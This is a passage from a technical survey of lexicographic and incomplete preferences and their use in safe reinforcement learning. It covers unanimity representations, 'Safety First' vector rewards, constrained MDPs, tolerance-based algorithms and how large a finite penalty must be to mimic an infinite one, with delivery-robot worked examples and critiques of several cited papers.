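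The proof uses the changes in probability p − q for which p is at least as good as q. By independence, these changes and their positive multiples form a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. By continuity, the cone includes its boundary. If p is not at least as good as q, then p − q lies outside the cone, and a plane separates it from the cone. That plane defines a utility that agrees with all the person's preferences but gives p a lower value than q, so the utilities do not all rank p at least as high as q.

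Different sets of utilities can represent the same preference. Adding a utility with u(B) = 0.7 to the undecided patient's set leaves the preference unchanged, because it is the average of the two already in it. Adding one with u(B) = 0.95 would make the patient undecided about more treatments. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preference exactly when, after all the constant functions are added to each, they generate the same closed cone of utilities. They also obtain a continuous Aumann utility by summing a suitable sequence of utilities from the set with rapidly shrinking weights.

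### Why unanimity needs continuity

No set of real-valued linear utilities can represent the patient who gives avoiding death unlimited priority. This patient prefers B to a lottery that gives A with probability 1 − ε and D with probability ε, for every positive ε. Every utility in the set would therefore have to satisfy

u(B) ≥ (1 − ε)u(A) + εu(D)

for every positive ε. As ε approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches u(A), so u(B) ≥ u(A) for every utility in the set. Unanimity then makes B at least as good as A, but the patient prefers A.

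Including ever larger penalties for death does not help. Suppose the set contains a utility for every whole number n from 1 upwards, with u(A) = 2, u(B) = 1 and u(D) = −n. The nth utility ranks B above the lottery only if ε is greater than 1/(n + 2). So for any positive risk below 1/3, the first utility ranks the lottery higher, while all those with large enough n rank B higher. The set therefore represents someone who is undecided between B and any such lottery, whereas the patient has a firm preference.

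The two forms of continuity are also no longer equivalent when preferences are incomplete. Under the limit condition, as before, if every mixture of x and y with some chance of x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. Under the mixing condition, if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x mixed with a small enough chance of z is still better than y.

The undecided patient satisfies the first and violates the second. They prefer a treatment with a 0.9 chance of a good result to B, because the utility with u(B) = 0.9 ranks the two equally and the other utility favours the treatment. But if we add any further risk of death, the utility with u(B) = 0.9 favours B, so the patient no longer prefers the treatment. Nothing in this patient's preferences is infinitely more important than anything else. A violation of the mixing condition is therefore evidence of unlimited priority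 only if the preference is complete.

McCarthy and colleagues report that, for preferences that satisfy independence, completeness follows from the limit condition together with a slightly stronger mixing condition, in which z can be any option. According to *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018), this is presumably why models of incomplete preferences assume only one of the two. McCarthy and colleagues also see the result as a reason to distrust the intuition behind both conditions, because they seem equally natural, yet anyone who accepts that rational preferences can be incomplete has to give up one of them.

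With finitely many outcomes, the limit condition and independence are enough for a representation by unanimity. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) prove that they are not enough for lotteries over an infinite compact space. Dubra and colleagues had left open whether the limit condition could replace their continuity condition, and this result shows that it cannot. It is still unknown whether a condition of intermediate strength would be enough.

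McCarthy and colleagues close the gap by adding a condition they call countable domination. It requires a countable list of improvements such that any other improvement is at most finitely many times greater than one on the list. Suppose each policy affects finitely many people, and one policy is at least as good as another only if nobody is worse off under it. If the population is countable, the list can contain, for each finite group, the improvement of giving everyone in the group one unit of benefit. If the population is uncountable, no such list exists, but unanimity among the people still represents the preference. Countable domination is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

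### Extensions without continuity

If we drop continuity, the utilities in the set must be lexicographic. An extension of an incomplete preference keeps all its strict preferences and ties, and also ranks some pairs that the original does not. Any preference that satisfies independence has a complete extension that also satisfies it, and one option is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good in every such extension. McCarthy and colleagues credit this theorem to Borie's *Lexicographic expected utility without completeness* (2016) and give their own proof.

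1. As in the proof of Hausner's theorem, turn the preference among lotteries into a ranking of changes in probability.
2. Take a change v that is neither an improvement, nor a worsening, nor neutral. To make v a worsening, count a change w as at least neutral whenever w + λv was already at least neutral for some λ ≥ 0. For example, −v now qualifies, because −v + v is zero.
3. Check that this reverses no earlier judgement. If w was an improvement and −w now counted as at least neutral, then λv − w would already have been at least neutral for some λ. So λv would have been an improvement, and v would not have been undecided.
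4. Repeat until nothing is undecided. With infinitely many comparisons, this step uses Zorn's lemma.

We could equally have made v an improvement. Each incomparable pair therefore has opposite rankings in different extensions, so the only rankings common to all extensions are those in the original preference.

By Hausner's theorem, each complete extension has a linear utility whose values are lists of real numbers in lexicographic order. A preference among lotteries therefore satisfies independence if and only if there is a set of such utilities for which one lottery is weakly preferred to another exactly when every utility in the set ranks it at least as high. Borie proved this for finitely many outcomes, where the lists are finite, and McCarthy and colleagues proved it in general.

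With a preference of this kind, a patient can put survival first and still be undecided between some options. Suppose there is a fourth outcome, C, in which the patient recovers well but with lasting pain. Two utilities both assign (0, 0) to D, (1, 0) to B and (1, 1) to A, but one assigns (1, 0.3) to C and the other (1, 0.8). The patient cannot compare a sure C with an even chance of A or B, which has the value (1, 0.5), and still cannot if the chance of A rises to 0.51. But if only one of the options carried any risk of death, the patient would choose the other.

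Someone can also be undecided about whether avoiding death has unlimited priority. Suppose one utility in the set gives it that priority, and the other has u(A) = 2, u(B) = 1 and u(D) = −1,000,000. This person refuses any risk of death of one in a million or more to get A instead of B. If the risk is positive but below about one in a million, the two utilities disagree and the person has no preference. If the risk is zero, the person prefers A.

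Earlier results in this area were one-directional, like Aumann's. For finitely many outcomes, Fishburn found a lexicographic utility that preserves every strict preference but also ranks options that the person cannot compare. Herzberg has a similar theorem for preferences with infinitely valued outcomes. Under his conditions, the person can be undecided only between lotteries that give those outcomes the same probabilities, because they always prefer a higher chance of the most valuable one.

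McCarthy and colleagues extend Chipman's argument to show that unanimity among lexicographic utilities can represent every transitive ranking, even one that violates independence. In the general theorem, independence adds only that the utilities can be linear in probabilities.

### Aryal's group of trade-offs

The theorems above assume the structure of lotteries. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, preprint, December 2025) starts with only a ranking of options and builds an ordered group from it.

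The elements of the group are lists such as "two of A minus three of B", which one can add and subtract. If A is at least as good as B, then A − B is a favourable trade, and so is any sum of favourable trades. Aryal proves that A − B is favourable only if a chain of preferences leads from B up to A, so the construction loses no information. Two lists count as equal if favourable trades lead from each to the other. A further step is meant to remove cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but it is redundant because the previous step already makes A, B and C equal.

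The result, which Aryal calls the ledger group, is only partially ordered, because some trades are neither favourable nor unfavourable. Any assignment of values that never reverses the ranking corresponds to exactly one map from the group that preserves addition and gives favourable trades non-negative values. The values can be real numbers or elements of any other ordered commutative group, including lists in lexicographic order. If the values are real, the maps form a cone that gives every admissible utility. With finitely many options, finitely many linear inequalities define this cone, so standard linear programming methods apply.

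For the outcomes A, B and D, the group contains the favourable trades A − B and B − D but does not determine their relative sizes. If u(D) = 0 and u(B) = 1, then u(A) = 2 and u(A) = 1,000 are both admissible. If the options are lotteries, the construction treats each as a separate item, so admissible utilities need not be linear in probabilities.

Aryal applies the construction to someone who ranks bundles (x, y) of two goods by x and uses y only to break ties. A continuous linear utility on the plane has the form αx + βy. If β were positive, enough of the second good could outweigh the first, as with the hospital's programmes, and if β were negative, more of the second good would lower utility. So β is zero, and the only admissible utilities are multiples of x, which ignore the second good and therefore do not represent the preference.

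This conclusion is correct, but parts of the argument are not. Aryal claims that every positive β is admissible unless continuity is required, but the ranking itself excludes them all. Aryal also suggests that discontinuous utilities can represent the lexicographic order, but Debreu proved that no real-valued utility can.

A set of real-valued utilities can still represent this order by unanimity if the utilities need not be linear. We get such a set by treating each position in Chipman's sequences of zeros and ones as a separate utility instead of ranking the positions by priority. All these utilities are admissible in Aryal's sense, and one bundle is at least as good as another exactly when no utility gives it a lower value. The same construction works for every transitive ranking, complete or not, so continuity is an obstacle to unanimity only when the utilities have to be linear or continuous.

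## Vector rewards in sequential decision problems

In the problems so far, an agent picks one lottery and receives its outcome. Often an agent instead makes a series of choices, each of which affects the later options. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A policy assigns each state an action, or a lottery over actions. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a reward n steps ahead is usually multiplied by γⁿ, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning consists of methods for finding good policies by trial and error.

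### The reward hypothesis

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a scalar reward, a single real number at each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some such reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences make the hypothesis true. They start from preferences among lotteries over finite histories (sequences of observations and actions).

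If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, they have a linear real utility u. We can then define the reward for a transition t after a history h as u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that happened earlier. In a Markov decision process, the reward may depend only on the latest transition. Bowling and colleagues therefore need a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that placing a transition t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which is the same for every pair of futures. To express this without mentioning utilities, they require indifference between two lotteries for all futures A and B:

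- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a linear real utility, with value zero for the empty history, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The reward r is unique apart from the choice of unit.

The fifth axiom can fail even when nothing has unlimited priority. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one of their examples, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states, as when a patrol robot must return by a different road from the one it took out. The south road is the better way back if the robot went out by the north road, and the worse way back if it went out by the south road. Multiplying a difference by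 a positive number cannot reverse its sign, so no γ(t) fits both cases. Recording the outbound road in the state solves this problem, but adding memory does not help with a violation of continuity.

### Memoryless preferences over sequences

Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and keep completeness, transitivity and independence. Their outcomes are finite sequences of events. They add an axiom, memorylessness, under which each event e has one of two effects. Placing e before lotteries over sequences either leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged or makes all the lotteries equally good. An event with the second effect is terminal, because nothing after it affects the ranking.

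According to their theorem, preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if they have a linear lexicographic utility with some finite number d of components, such that

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

for every event e and sequence τ. The reward r(e) is a list of d real numbers. Γ(e) is a d × d matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, or with zeros everywhere if e is terminal. It plays the role of the discount factor.

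The proof relies on how far preferences determine a lexicographic utility. If e is not terminal, lotteries over τ have the same ranking with or without e in front. The utility of "e followed by τ" is therefore another utility for the same preferences, so it can differ from u(τ) only in the permitted ways. With two components, this means

u₁(e followed by τ) = r₁(e) + αu₁(τ)

u₂(e followed by τ) = r₂(e) + βu₂(τ) + cu₁(τ),

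where α and β are positive and c can be any real number. The two components can have different discount factors, and the first component of the future can affect the second component of the present. Earlier work on lexicographic rewards typically assumes that c is zero.

### The "Safety First" utility

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many components a preference needs. The "Safety First" axiom makes any lottery with a chance of a critically unsafe outcome worse than any lottery without one. Under this axiom, two components are enough if preferences over safe outcomes satisfy continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues give the unsafe outcome the utility (−1, 0) and each safe outcome o the utility (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary linear utility. A lottery that is safe with probability s, and whose safe outcomes have an average utility of v, has the utility (s − 1, sv).

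For sequences, memorylessness gives

u(e followed by τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

if e is neither unsafe nor terminal. The matrix Γ(e) has 1 and 0 in its first row and r(e) and γ(e) in its second. The first component is minus the probability of disaster. It passes back through each event unchanged, so a disaster is equally bad however late it comes. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so a reward counts only if no disaster follows.

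Treating all disasters as equally bad requires cancelling these rewards. If a reward still counted after a disaster, a disaster after a large reward would be better than one after a small reward. Someone who cares how much a robot delivers before it injures a person does not satisfy the assumptions.

### A delivery robot with four moves

Suppose a delivery robot makes four moves per shift, and rewards are not discounted. Each move across ice carries a 10 per cent risk of injuring someone, and an injury ends the shift. On its first move, the robot turns left or right, with no risk or reward. If it turns right, it crosses ice on moves 2 and 3 and then makes a delivery worth 50. If it turns left, it comes to a junction with two roads.

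- On the upper road, it makes a delivery worth 11, then crosses ice, then makes a move with no reward.
- On the lower road, it crosses ice, then makes two deliveries worth 6 each.

We work backwards from the end of the shift, which has utility (0, 0). A move across ice gives 0.1 × (−1, 0) plus 0.9 times the utility of what follows. For other moves we use the recursion with γ(e) = 1.

| Route | Before move 4 | Before move 3 | Before move 2 |
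|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (0, 50) | (−0.1, 45) | (−0.19, 40.5) |
| Left, upper road | (0, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 9.9) |
| Left, lower road | (0, 6) | (0, 12) | (−0.1, 10.8) |

At the start, the robot turns left because −0.1 is greater than −0.19, even though this gives up a much larger expected reward. At the junction, the two roads are equally safe, so it takes the lower road, which has the higher second component. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with a similar four-step problem, in which the move depends on safety in one state and on reward in another, where both directions are equally safe.

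The entry below the diagonal affects the robot's choice at the junction. The robot earns the 11 on the upper road before it reaches the ice, so the ordinary expected sum of rewards is 11 for the upper road and 10.8 for the lower. A robot that kept separate totals for safety and reward would take the upper road.

### Whether finitely many components are enough

According to the preprint of the theorem, all preferences that satisfy the axioms can be represented with a finite number of components. Shakerinava and colleagues also call the general case "d-dimensional" in the abstract of their NeurIPS version. But an event can happen any number of times, so even a single event gives infinitely many sequences.

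We can test the claim with a single event a. Let aⁿ stand for n repetitions of it, and let

u(aⁿ) = 1 + ε + ε² + … + εⁿ⁻¹,

where ε is an infinitesimal. The empty sequence has utility zero, and each lottery has the average utility of its sequences. The resulting preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. They are also memoryless, because placing another a in front changes a utility x to 1 + εx, which never alters the ranking of two utilities.

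No utility with finitely many real components can represent these preferences. The first repetition adds 1, the second adds ε, the third adds ε², and each gain is infinitely smaller than the one before. In a lexicographic utility, the first non-zero entry of each gain would therefore have to come later in the list of components than that of the gain before. A utility with d components has no position left for the gain from repetition d + 1, so the theorem is false as the preprint states it.

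Allowing infinitely many components does not fully solve the problem. If we represent aⁿ by a list of n ones followed by zeros, placing another a in front shifts every entry one position along and puts a 1 in the first position. The matrix for this shift has zeros on the diagonal, but the theorem requires positive numbers there. A positive diagonal would keep each gain at the same level of priority, while in this example an earlier event makes every later gain infinitely smaller. A Hahn field can express this more simply, with an infinitesimal discount factor ε.

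The error comes from applying a finite-dimensional version of Hausner's theorem to infinitely many outcomes. Adding an axiom that limits the number of levels, such as Nakamura's, would make the claim true. The error does not affect the two-component utility for "Safety First", because its proof builds the components directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The claim also holds if there are finitely many events, all with the same real discount factor γ. Every utility is then a weighted sum of the rewards of individual events, so there can be no more levels than events.

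### Optimal policies when safety is not discounted

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove a theorem about stationary policies, whose choice of action depends only on the current state, in processes with finitely many states and actions. If every diagonal entry of every matrix Γ(e) is less than 1, a stationary policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always chooses among the actions with the lexicographically highest value. At least one such policy is deterministic.

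The proof treats the components one at a time. Ordinary theory gives the best actions for the first component, and we discard the other actions. The remaining policies all have the same value in the first component, so its effect on the second is a fixed amount that we can add to the reward. The second component is then an ordinary problem with fewer actions, and we repeat the procedure for the remaining components.

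In the "Safety First" utility, the first diagonal entry is exactly 1, so the theorem does not cover the case that motivates the theory. Discounting safety would change the preferences. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 10 per cent risk of disaster now would lower the safety value by 0.1, but an 11 per cent risk one step later would lower it by only 0.099, so the agent would choose the greater risk.

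If one component of the reward is not discounted, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can either wait, with reward (0, 0), or finish a task, with reward (1, −1), which ends the process. The first component is not discounted, and the second has a discount factor of 0.9. Finishing after n waits has utility (1, −0.9ⁿ), so waiting once more is always better. But waiting forever has utility (0, 0), which is worse than finishing at any time.

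This cannot happen with the safety component, provided that an endless run without a disaster counts as safe. The only non-zero reward in that component is the loss from a disaster, so an agent never misses a gain by delaying. In a finite process, a policy that never raises the lowest achievable probability of disaster therefore achieves that probability. If rewards in the second component have a discount factor below 1, the rest of the proof works as before, and a stationary deterministic optimal policy exists. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) gives a related result that does not depend on discounting. If every payoff has a finite expected value under every strategy, and some strategy is lexicographically optimal, then some strategy that never randomises is also lexicographically optimal. For a wider class of payoffs, an optimal strategy may have to randomise.

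The four-move example needs no discounting because every shift ends. If the robot could instead stay in its depot without risk, it would never cross ice to make a delivery.

### Constrained decision processes

Engineers more often express safety requirements through a constrained Markov decision process, where the agent maximises one expected reward while keeping other expected totals within fixed limits. In the robot example, suppose the risk of injury can be at most 14.5 per cent. Turning left carries a 10 per cent risk, and turning right 19 per cent. The robot now keeps separate totals for risk and reward, so whatever it earns before an injury still counts. If it never randomises, it has to turn left, and its best choice is then the upper road, with an expected reward of 11. If it turns right half the time, the overall risk is exactly 14.5 per cent and the expected reward is 25.75, so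 the optimal policy randomises.

*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that randomising never improves the best achievable value in a problem with a single discounted objective. The same is true of a lexicographic objective, because the average of two vectors never ranks above the better one. Randomising can help with a constrained objective, and Shakerinava and colleagues trace this difference to the independence axiom. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, while Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can also violate independence.

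The robot's limit violates both axioms. Turning left is better than turning right because turning right exceeds the limit. Now suppose that, whichever way the robot turns, the shift has a 50 per cent chance of being cancelled, with no risk and no reward. The risk from turning right falls to 9.5 per cent, so both options are within the limit and turning right is better. This reversal violates independence. The limit also violates continuity, because no lottery between turning left and turning right is exactly as good as a cancelled shift. A lottery is better than the cancelled shift if the chance of turning right is at most one half, and worse if the chance is any higher.

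The best action in a constrained process can also depend on where the agent might have started. Suppose half of all shifts start on a road where a 19 per cent risk is unavoidable. To keep the average risk at 14.5 per cent, the robot must always turn left in the other half. A lexicographic robot turns left whatever happens in other shifts.

A risk limit of zero gives the same choices as the lexicographic rule if some policy has no risk. Here the lowest achievable risk is 10 per cent, so no policy satisfies a limit of 5 per cent, but the lexicographic rule still picks the safest route. A constraint suits someone who knows how much risk is acceptable, while someone who wants to minimise risk without knowing how low it can go is better served by a lexicographic objective.

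### Learning with tolerances

Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a lexicographic learning algorithm in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, generalise it and prove that their own versions converge. In one family of algorithms, the agent learns a separate estimate of each action's long-run value for each reward. It keeps the actions whose value on the first reward is within a tolerance of the best, then those within the tolerance on the second, and so on. Without a tolerance, small errors in the estimates would break almost every tie on the first reward, and the other rewards would rarely affect the choice. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, had already introduced a similar allowance, called slack, to let agents accept a small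 loss on the first objective in return for improvements on the others.

The convergence theorem for these algorithms requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state. This condition makes sense only if it applies to actions whose values differ. Otherwise it would exclude exact ties, which make the smallest difference zero, and without ties the first reward alone determines every choice. Even under the narrower reading, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that one generally cannot know the smallest difference in advance.

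They also show that, for any tolerance τ, the loss on each of the first two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ) in the limit. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss could be as large as 0.1. The bound goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so it provides no guarantee for undiscounted safety.

A tolerance can also override the priority it is meant to implement. With a tolerance of 0.1, the delivery robot would treat injury risks of 10 and 19 per cent as equal and turn right. In other cases, choices between pairs of options form a cycle. Suppose three routes have risks of 0, 6 and 12 per cent and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With the same tolerance, the robot chooses the second route over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third. No utility function can represent these choices, whether its values are real numbers, vectors or infinitesimals.

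The other family of algorithms adjusts a policy's parameters directly. It improves the first objective quickly and each later objective more slowly, and uses penalties to keep earlier objectives from falling more than a tolerance below the level they have reached. Skalse and colleagues tested both families against three algorithms for constrained problems, running each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments.

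- In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart that should stay in a safe region. The lexicographic algorithms all learned fairly safe policies, and the value-based one earned the most reward among the safer algorithms.
- In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares and moves in a random direction a tenth of the time. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-based ones earned the most, with safety similar to two of the constrained algorithms.
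- In Intersection, the agent drives through dense traffic. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward.

Skalse and colleagues describe the Intersection result as failing gracefully, since the agent improves the second objective when the first is too hard. This is worrying when the first objective is safety, because an agent that has not learned how to avoid collisions may treat its options as equally safe and just drive to its destination.

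### Successors from 2025 and 2026

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. Their method uses each objective's gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves that objective fastest. Among the directions that do not worsen any higher-priority objective, it chooses the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective. For example, if the higher-priority objective has gradient (1, 0) and the lower has gradient (−1, 2), following the second gradient would worsen the first objective, so the method removes the conflicting part and moves in the direction (0, 2). To keep the higher-priority objectives improving too, it regularly trains on only the top few.

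In tests in a two-dimensional navigation environment, they report better performance and stability than two earlier lexicographic methods, including one by Skalse and colleagues. For problems with fewer than 100 objectives, their way of calculating the direction was faster than general-purpose software, by up to 20 times. The default tolerance of zero does not guarantee strict priority. At a maximum of the first objective, its gradient is zero, so the method excludes no direction, and a step of any finite size may lower that objective. Their convergence theorem assumes that the steps shrink towards zero, and the policy it guarantees may be only locally optimal.

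*Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue, Bu and colleagues, 2025) bounds a learning agent's total loss on each objective over K episodes when rewards and transition probabilities are modelled as linear functions of known features. If the linear model is exact, the bound for the first objective grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound is 1 + λ times as large for the second objective and 1 + λ + λ² times as large for the third, where λ measures the trade-off between conflicting objectives.

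*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems where trial and error would be dangerous. It trains a policy on recorded data, first to minimise a safety cost and then to maximise reward. The paper reports fewer safety violations and better performance than constrained methods on DSRL, a standard set of test problems. But the second phase accepts any policy whose expected cost is within a fixed budget, so the objective is constrained rather than lexicographic unless the budget equals the lowest achievable cost.

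Other recent methods come closer to a strict order. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an agent compares actions first by expected norm violations, then by non-compliance with norms it has overridden, and finally by reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) calculates policies for a known environment one objective at a time and allows a tolerance of zero.

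The word "lexicographic" can also describe a scalar reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains language models to generate scientific ideas and scores each idea against a checklist of five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of criteria it meets. An idea that meets all five primary criteria gets 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria and all four secondary ones gets 7, even though a lexicographic order would rank the first idea higher.

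## Whether a large finite penalty can replace an infinite one

Engineers usually give a learning agent a scalar reward and subtract a large penalty when the agent causes a disaster. In general, a finite penalty cannot give unlimited priority to avoiding disaster, because the agent will accept a small enough risk of disaster for any fixed gain. But it may lead to the same choices as an infinite penalty if the agent never faces a risk that small.

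### How large the weight must be

Suppose each option has a first component x, which has unlimited priority, and a second component y. We want to replace the pair with the single number wx + y, where w is a positive weight. Let d be the smallest difference between two different values of x, and let H be the largest difference between two values of y. An option with a higher x gains at least wd from the first component and loses at most H from the second. It therefore always ranks higher if

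w > H/d.

Options with the same x are still ranked by y, so any such weight reproduces the lexicographic order. If two options differ by exactly d in x and by H in the opposite direction in y, no smaller weight reproduces it.

The hospital counts prevented deaths in whole numbers, so d is 1. If its programmes improve at most 1,000 patients, any weight above 1,000 is enough, which is why 1,001m + n reproduced its choices.

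For lotteries, d is the smallest nonzero difference in the probability of disaster. Suppose the patient's second component ranges from 0 to 100. If any two unequal risks of death differ by at least one in a million, the weight must exceed 100 million. If the minimum difference is one in a billion, the weight must exceed 100 billion. If differences can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is large enough.

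### The best policy in a finite process

If a decision process is known and has finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty weight on risk is large enough to select the best policy. Suppose every run eventually ends, so that neither safety nor reward needs discounting. Only finitely many policies never randomise and depend only on the current state, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between their risks and a largest difference between their expected rewards. If the weight exceeds the largest reward difference divided by the smallest risk difference, the safest of these policies score highest, and reward decides among them. Randomising cannot raise the best score.

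The delivery robot could turn left, with utility (−0.1, 10.8), or right, with utility (−0.19, 40.5). Turning right adds 29.7 to the reward and 0.09 to the risk, so any weight w on risk above 29.7/0.09 = 330 makes the robot turn left. The "Safety First" utility also cancels earnings from before an injury, so the penalty for an injury must be w plus everything the robot has earned that shift to reproduce its choice at the junction.

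A weight that picks out the best policy may still rank other policies wrongly. With a weight of 1,000, compare these two.

- The robot always turns left and takes the upper road. Its utility is (−0.1, 9.9), so it scores −90.1.
- The robot turns right 1 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the lower road. Its utility is (−0.1009, 11.097), so it scores about −89.8.

The first policy is safer, but the second has the higher score. Raising the weight reverses their ranking, but for any finite weight, a small enough chance of turning right creates another pair with the same problem. This matters because learning algorithms often stop before they reach the best policy. Shakerinava and colleagues list reliable comparison of suboptimal policies as an advantage of expected utility theory, and a penalty chosen only to rank the best policy first does not provide it.

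### Why the weight depends on the environment

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for processes that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. Their formula is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C.

The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. The formula is a version of H/d, since the reward range times D limits how much total reward can differ.

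In one of their examples, the agent walks along a chain of four states, and a parameter p controls how random its moves are. With p = 0, a penalty just above 2 is enough. For p below 1/2, C equals 1 − 2p. At p = 0.49, C is therefore 0.02, and dividing by it is enough to make the required penalty 50 times larger, even though the agent's goal is the same.

The formula divides by C, which is zero if two policies are equally safe. The delivery robot has this problem because its two left-hand roads carry the same risk. Setting C to the smallest non-zero difference avoids the problem and gives a penalty of about 2,170, more than six times what the robot needs. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies. In their tests on the chain, some smaller penalties, calculated without the diameter, still produce safe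 policies when p is close to 1/2.

A large enough finite penalty is easier to find when each action has only one possible result, because each policy's risk of failure is then either 0 or 1. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in such systems, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty always leads the agent to avoid failure wherever it can, and that larger penalties do too. It adds that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate.

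Discounting raises the penalty because it makes a later disaster count for less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every later step. If an unsafe action can take up to n steps to lead to disaster, the agent avoids it whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.1 if n is 10, about 150 if n is 500 and about 23,000 if n is 1,000.

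A penalty that works in one environment can therefore fail in another. Suppose the delivery robot, with a penalty of 1,000 for an injury, moves to a depot with two routes whose risks are 10 and 10.1 per cent. If the riskier route earns 5 more, the robot takes it, because the extra risk adds only 1 to the expected penalty. The penalty would have to be above 5,000 for the robot to choose the safer route, while the lexicographic utility needs no adjustment. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, but they want to specify preferences without knowing the environment.

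Nangue Tasse and colleagues try to avoid the problem by letting the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. It bases the penalty on the gap between its highest and lowest estimates of long-run value, and where outcomes are random, it raises the penalty as it keeps entering unsafe states by accident. This is reasonable in a simulator but a poor method where accidents can be fatal, because the agent learns by having them.

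### Equivalent weights in goal programming

Researchers in goal programming, a branch of multi-objective optimisation, faced the same problem decades earlier. The preemptive method optimises the objectives one at a time, in order of priority. The nonpreemptive method maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights 1, 1/M, 1/M² and so on. Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) covers how to characterise and compute weights that give the same solutions as the preemptive method. For linear programs, whose objectives and constraints are all linear, Sherali and Soyster showed in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983) that some finite M always makes the two methods give the same solutions.

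H/d cannot explain this result, because differences in the first objective can be arbitrarily small in a linear program. Suppose a hospital divides £1 million between two programmes whose results are proportional to spending. Spending it all on the first would prevent 3 deaths, while spending it all on the second would prevent 2.999 deaths and improve the health of 1,000 patients. The hospital can move as little money as it likes to the second programme, but it always gives up one prevented death for every million patients whose health improves. If it gives each prevented death more than a million times the weight of one patient's improvement, it will therefore spend everything on the first programme. A bounded linear program has finitely many corners, and some corner is always optimal, so we can compare corners as we compared policies in a finite decision process.

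If the trade-off between reward and risk is curved, there may be no finite penalty large enough to reproduce the lexicographic choice. Suppose a robot can choose any speed s from 0 to 1, which earns a reward of s and carries an injury risk of s²/100. If avoiding injury takes lexicographic priority, the robot stands still. With a finite injury penalty w of at least 50, it maximises s − ws²/100 by moving at speed 50/w. A penalty of 1,000 gives a speed of 0.05, and no finite penalty brings the speed to zero, because the reward per unit of risk, 100/s, grows without bound as s approaches zero.

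Even when a finite M exists, it may be hard to find. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev point out that finding M and solving the weighted problem can take longer than the preemptive method, which solves at most one program per objective. They avoid the search for M by using weights 1, ε, ε² and so on, where ε is infinitesimal, and solving a single program with a modified simplex algorithm.

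To rank a list of alternatives, Hnatiienko calculates weights from the values that occur in the list. These weights can be much smaller than a general bound, but adding an alternative to the list may make them too small.

### Rounding errors and rare disasters

A sufficient weight may also be too large for a computer to use accurately. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷ (about 67 million and 134 million), neighbouring floating-point numbers are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,003 to 100,000,000. A second component between 0 and 100, added to 100 million, can produce only 13 different totals.

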